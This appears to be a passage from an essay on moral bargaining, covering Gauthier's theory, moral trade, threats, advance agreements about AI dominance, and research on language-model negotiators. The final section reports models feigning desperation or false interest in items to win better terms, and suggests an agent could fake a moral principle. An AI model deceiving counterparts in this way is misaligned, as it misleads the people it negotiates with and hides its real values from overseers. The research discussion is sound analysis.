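The agents discussed so far bring their moral views to the negotiation. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that morality itself consists of the constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain. If he was right, agents could reach genuine moral agreement by bargaining, because nothing beyond such a bargain would determine what is right.

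Gauthier began with people who want to do as well as they can for themselves. He thought a rational person would become disposed to cooperate with others who are likely to cooperate, in order to escape prisoner's dilemmas. Other people can often tell whether someone is likely to cheat, and they leave cheats out of profitable arrangements.

The parties then have to divide what they gain by cooperating. Gauthier measured what each party gives up as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and proposed making the largest fraction as small as possible. With two parties, this usually gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. In the budget case, if neither agent gets anything without an agreement, Gauthier's rule allocates about 71 units to Q, and each agent gives up about 12% of the most it could have gained.

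An obvious objection to bargaining is that it rewards power. In 1955, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to divide practice time between a pianist and a trumpeter in adjoining rooms. He gave the trumpeter more evenings because the trumpeter minded less if both played at once, and so had less to lose if they failed to agree. John Rawls replied that what people could extract from each other by threats has nothing to do with justice.

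Gauthier tried to answer this objection by restricting the disagreement point. Under his version of a condition from John Locke, nobody may bring to the bargain anything they gained by leaving others worse off than those others would have been in their absence, so a master can't count his control over slaves as a starting advantage. Gauthier argued that this condition was in everyone's interest, because slaves who agreed to serve in exchange for an end to beatings would have no reason to keep working once the beatings stopped.

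This reply works well when the weaker party can eventually rebel or withhold its labour. A master who expects to stay in control has much less reason to accept Gauthier's condition. If he should accept it anyway because slavery is unfair, part of morality comes before the bargain. The condition also allows unequal outcomes when one party owns more or can manage better alone.

As Gauthier acknowledged, the theory also gives no direct protection to those who can't offer others anything in return, such as animals and some people with severe disabilities. A and B happen to care about the badly off, but two purely self-interested agents dividing the same budget could keep it all. On Gauthier's account, the badly off would have no grounds for complaint unless they had something to offer.

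### How much trade could achieve

Bargaining might give people with different moral views most of what they want, even if it can't establish what is right. Forethought imagines a case where most people want a pleasant society by common-sense standards and would be content with the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. If the utilitarians get all the other galaxies, both groups come close to their ideal, because the majority's wishes are limited.

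Trade is harder when every party values each extra galaxy as much as the last. The parties can still gain by creating a *hybrid good*, which is valuable on two views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who have plenty of both. But if two such groups start with one galaxy each, each can at most double the value it would get without trade, and only if both galaxies turn out almost perfect by both standards.

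Close moral views can also be harder to reconcile than distant ones. Two people who agree that everyone should worship but disagree about which god may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a larger source of gains. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty abroad. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person values using their own galaxy for a private project at 1,000, values any galaxy used for a shared moral goal at 1, and doesn't value other people's private projects. Acting alone, each person would choose a private project and get 1,000, but if they all gave their galaxies to the shared goal, each would get 1,000,000.

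Each of them would do better still by keeping their own galaxy while the others contributed to the shared goal. Forethought found this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even assuming very capable AI. People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the shared goal, so that they had no reason to contribute. Taxation is the best-tested solution, so Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can collect taxes.

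The result depends on the numbers and on what people want. If the example had only 500 people, the shared goal would be worth 500 to each, and they would do better to keep their galaxies. Some people may also spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral goals however much good it does, in which case coordination wouldn't lead them to give more. Even when coordination does increase giving, the goal people share may be a bad one.

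### Threats

A party can also bargain by threatening to make failure worse for the other side. Suppose A and B would normally split the budget evenly, but B credibly threatens to destroy all of it unless A agrees to its terms. Both would now get nothing if talks failed, so under Nash's rule Q receives 100 units instead of 50. B gains 100 by its own count and A loses 25, although B never carries out the threat. The same threat from A would also favour Q, so A has no reason to make it. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cover parties that choose their threats before they bargain.

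A person's moral convictions give others another way to threaten them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he complies or refuses, the world is probably worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. A moral trade, by contrast, leaves both parties better off by their own standards than they would have been without each other.

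Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of what trade achieves. On some moral views, terrible outcomes count for much more than good ones, and suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it. The harm from a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could then outweigh most of the good done with the rest. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

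A strong legal system could forbid such threats, but groups that expect to gain from them might not agree to it. A majority could also use the law to ban things that a minority values highly, preventing the trades that would help that minority most.

### Agreements made in advance

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will be stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to dominate the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each government values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each of them 5,000, but once one side is clearly ahead, it has little reason to sign.

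The leading side would also have a reason to break an agreement it had signed. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the agreement once, or could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Both ideas rely on untested technology, and a country might be able to develop a decisive weapon in secret.

People could make similar agreements about moral questions. Suppose Ava would be much more motivated to do good if moral realism were true, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on it. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI judge they both trust eventually concludes that realism is true, and that Ava will pay Ben if it concludes that realism is false. Each would have more resources in the situation where they most want them. They would first have to agree on the judge and the exact question, which might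 be nearly as hard as agreeing about realism.

The main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought propose safeguards such as limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their future claims, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

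### Negotiation between language models

Researchers have tested language models mostly on bargains over prices and goods, where an agent's interests are easy to specify. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Federico Bianchi and colleagues had models trade resources, divide money and haggle over a sale. Pretending to be desperate improved a model's payoff by about 20% against GPT-4. Claiming to be poor gave the other model a reason to consider a different division fair only if it accepted the claim as true.

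In a much larger test, people competed to write instructions for AI negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, reports on more than 180,000 of the resulting negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. In both studies, the agents' manner affected the terms. If the same is true of moral bargains, the division between P and Q could depend on how someone told A and B to talk, even if their moral views and the disagreement point stayed the same.

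Differences in negotiating ability could also affect moral bargains. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, tested models that bought and sold consumer products for users. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A developer whose model negotiates better could therefore get more of its preferred ethics into a joint decision without having better arguments.

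All these experiments used models that newer ones have replaced, and none gave the agents opposing moral standards. *Learning to Negotiate* did use conflicting values, but an agreement between its agents doesn't show whether either side's values changed. The budget case would make this easier to check. An experimenter could set the cost of failure at 100%, 20% or nothing, see whether the agents send something like 100, 85 or 50 units to Q, and then ask each agent separately at what probability it would switch from P to Q. If the divisions varied with the cost of failure but the switching points stayed at 2/3 and 1/6, the agents would have bargained without persuading each other.

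That check assumes that the agents report their values honestly, but a good negotiator may have reason not to. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents on 5,808 human dialogues about dividing a few objects, then had them practise against each other. Some agents learned to feign interest in an object that was worth nothing to them so they could later concede it. An agent in a moral negotiation could likewise pretend to hold a principle and later concede it.
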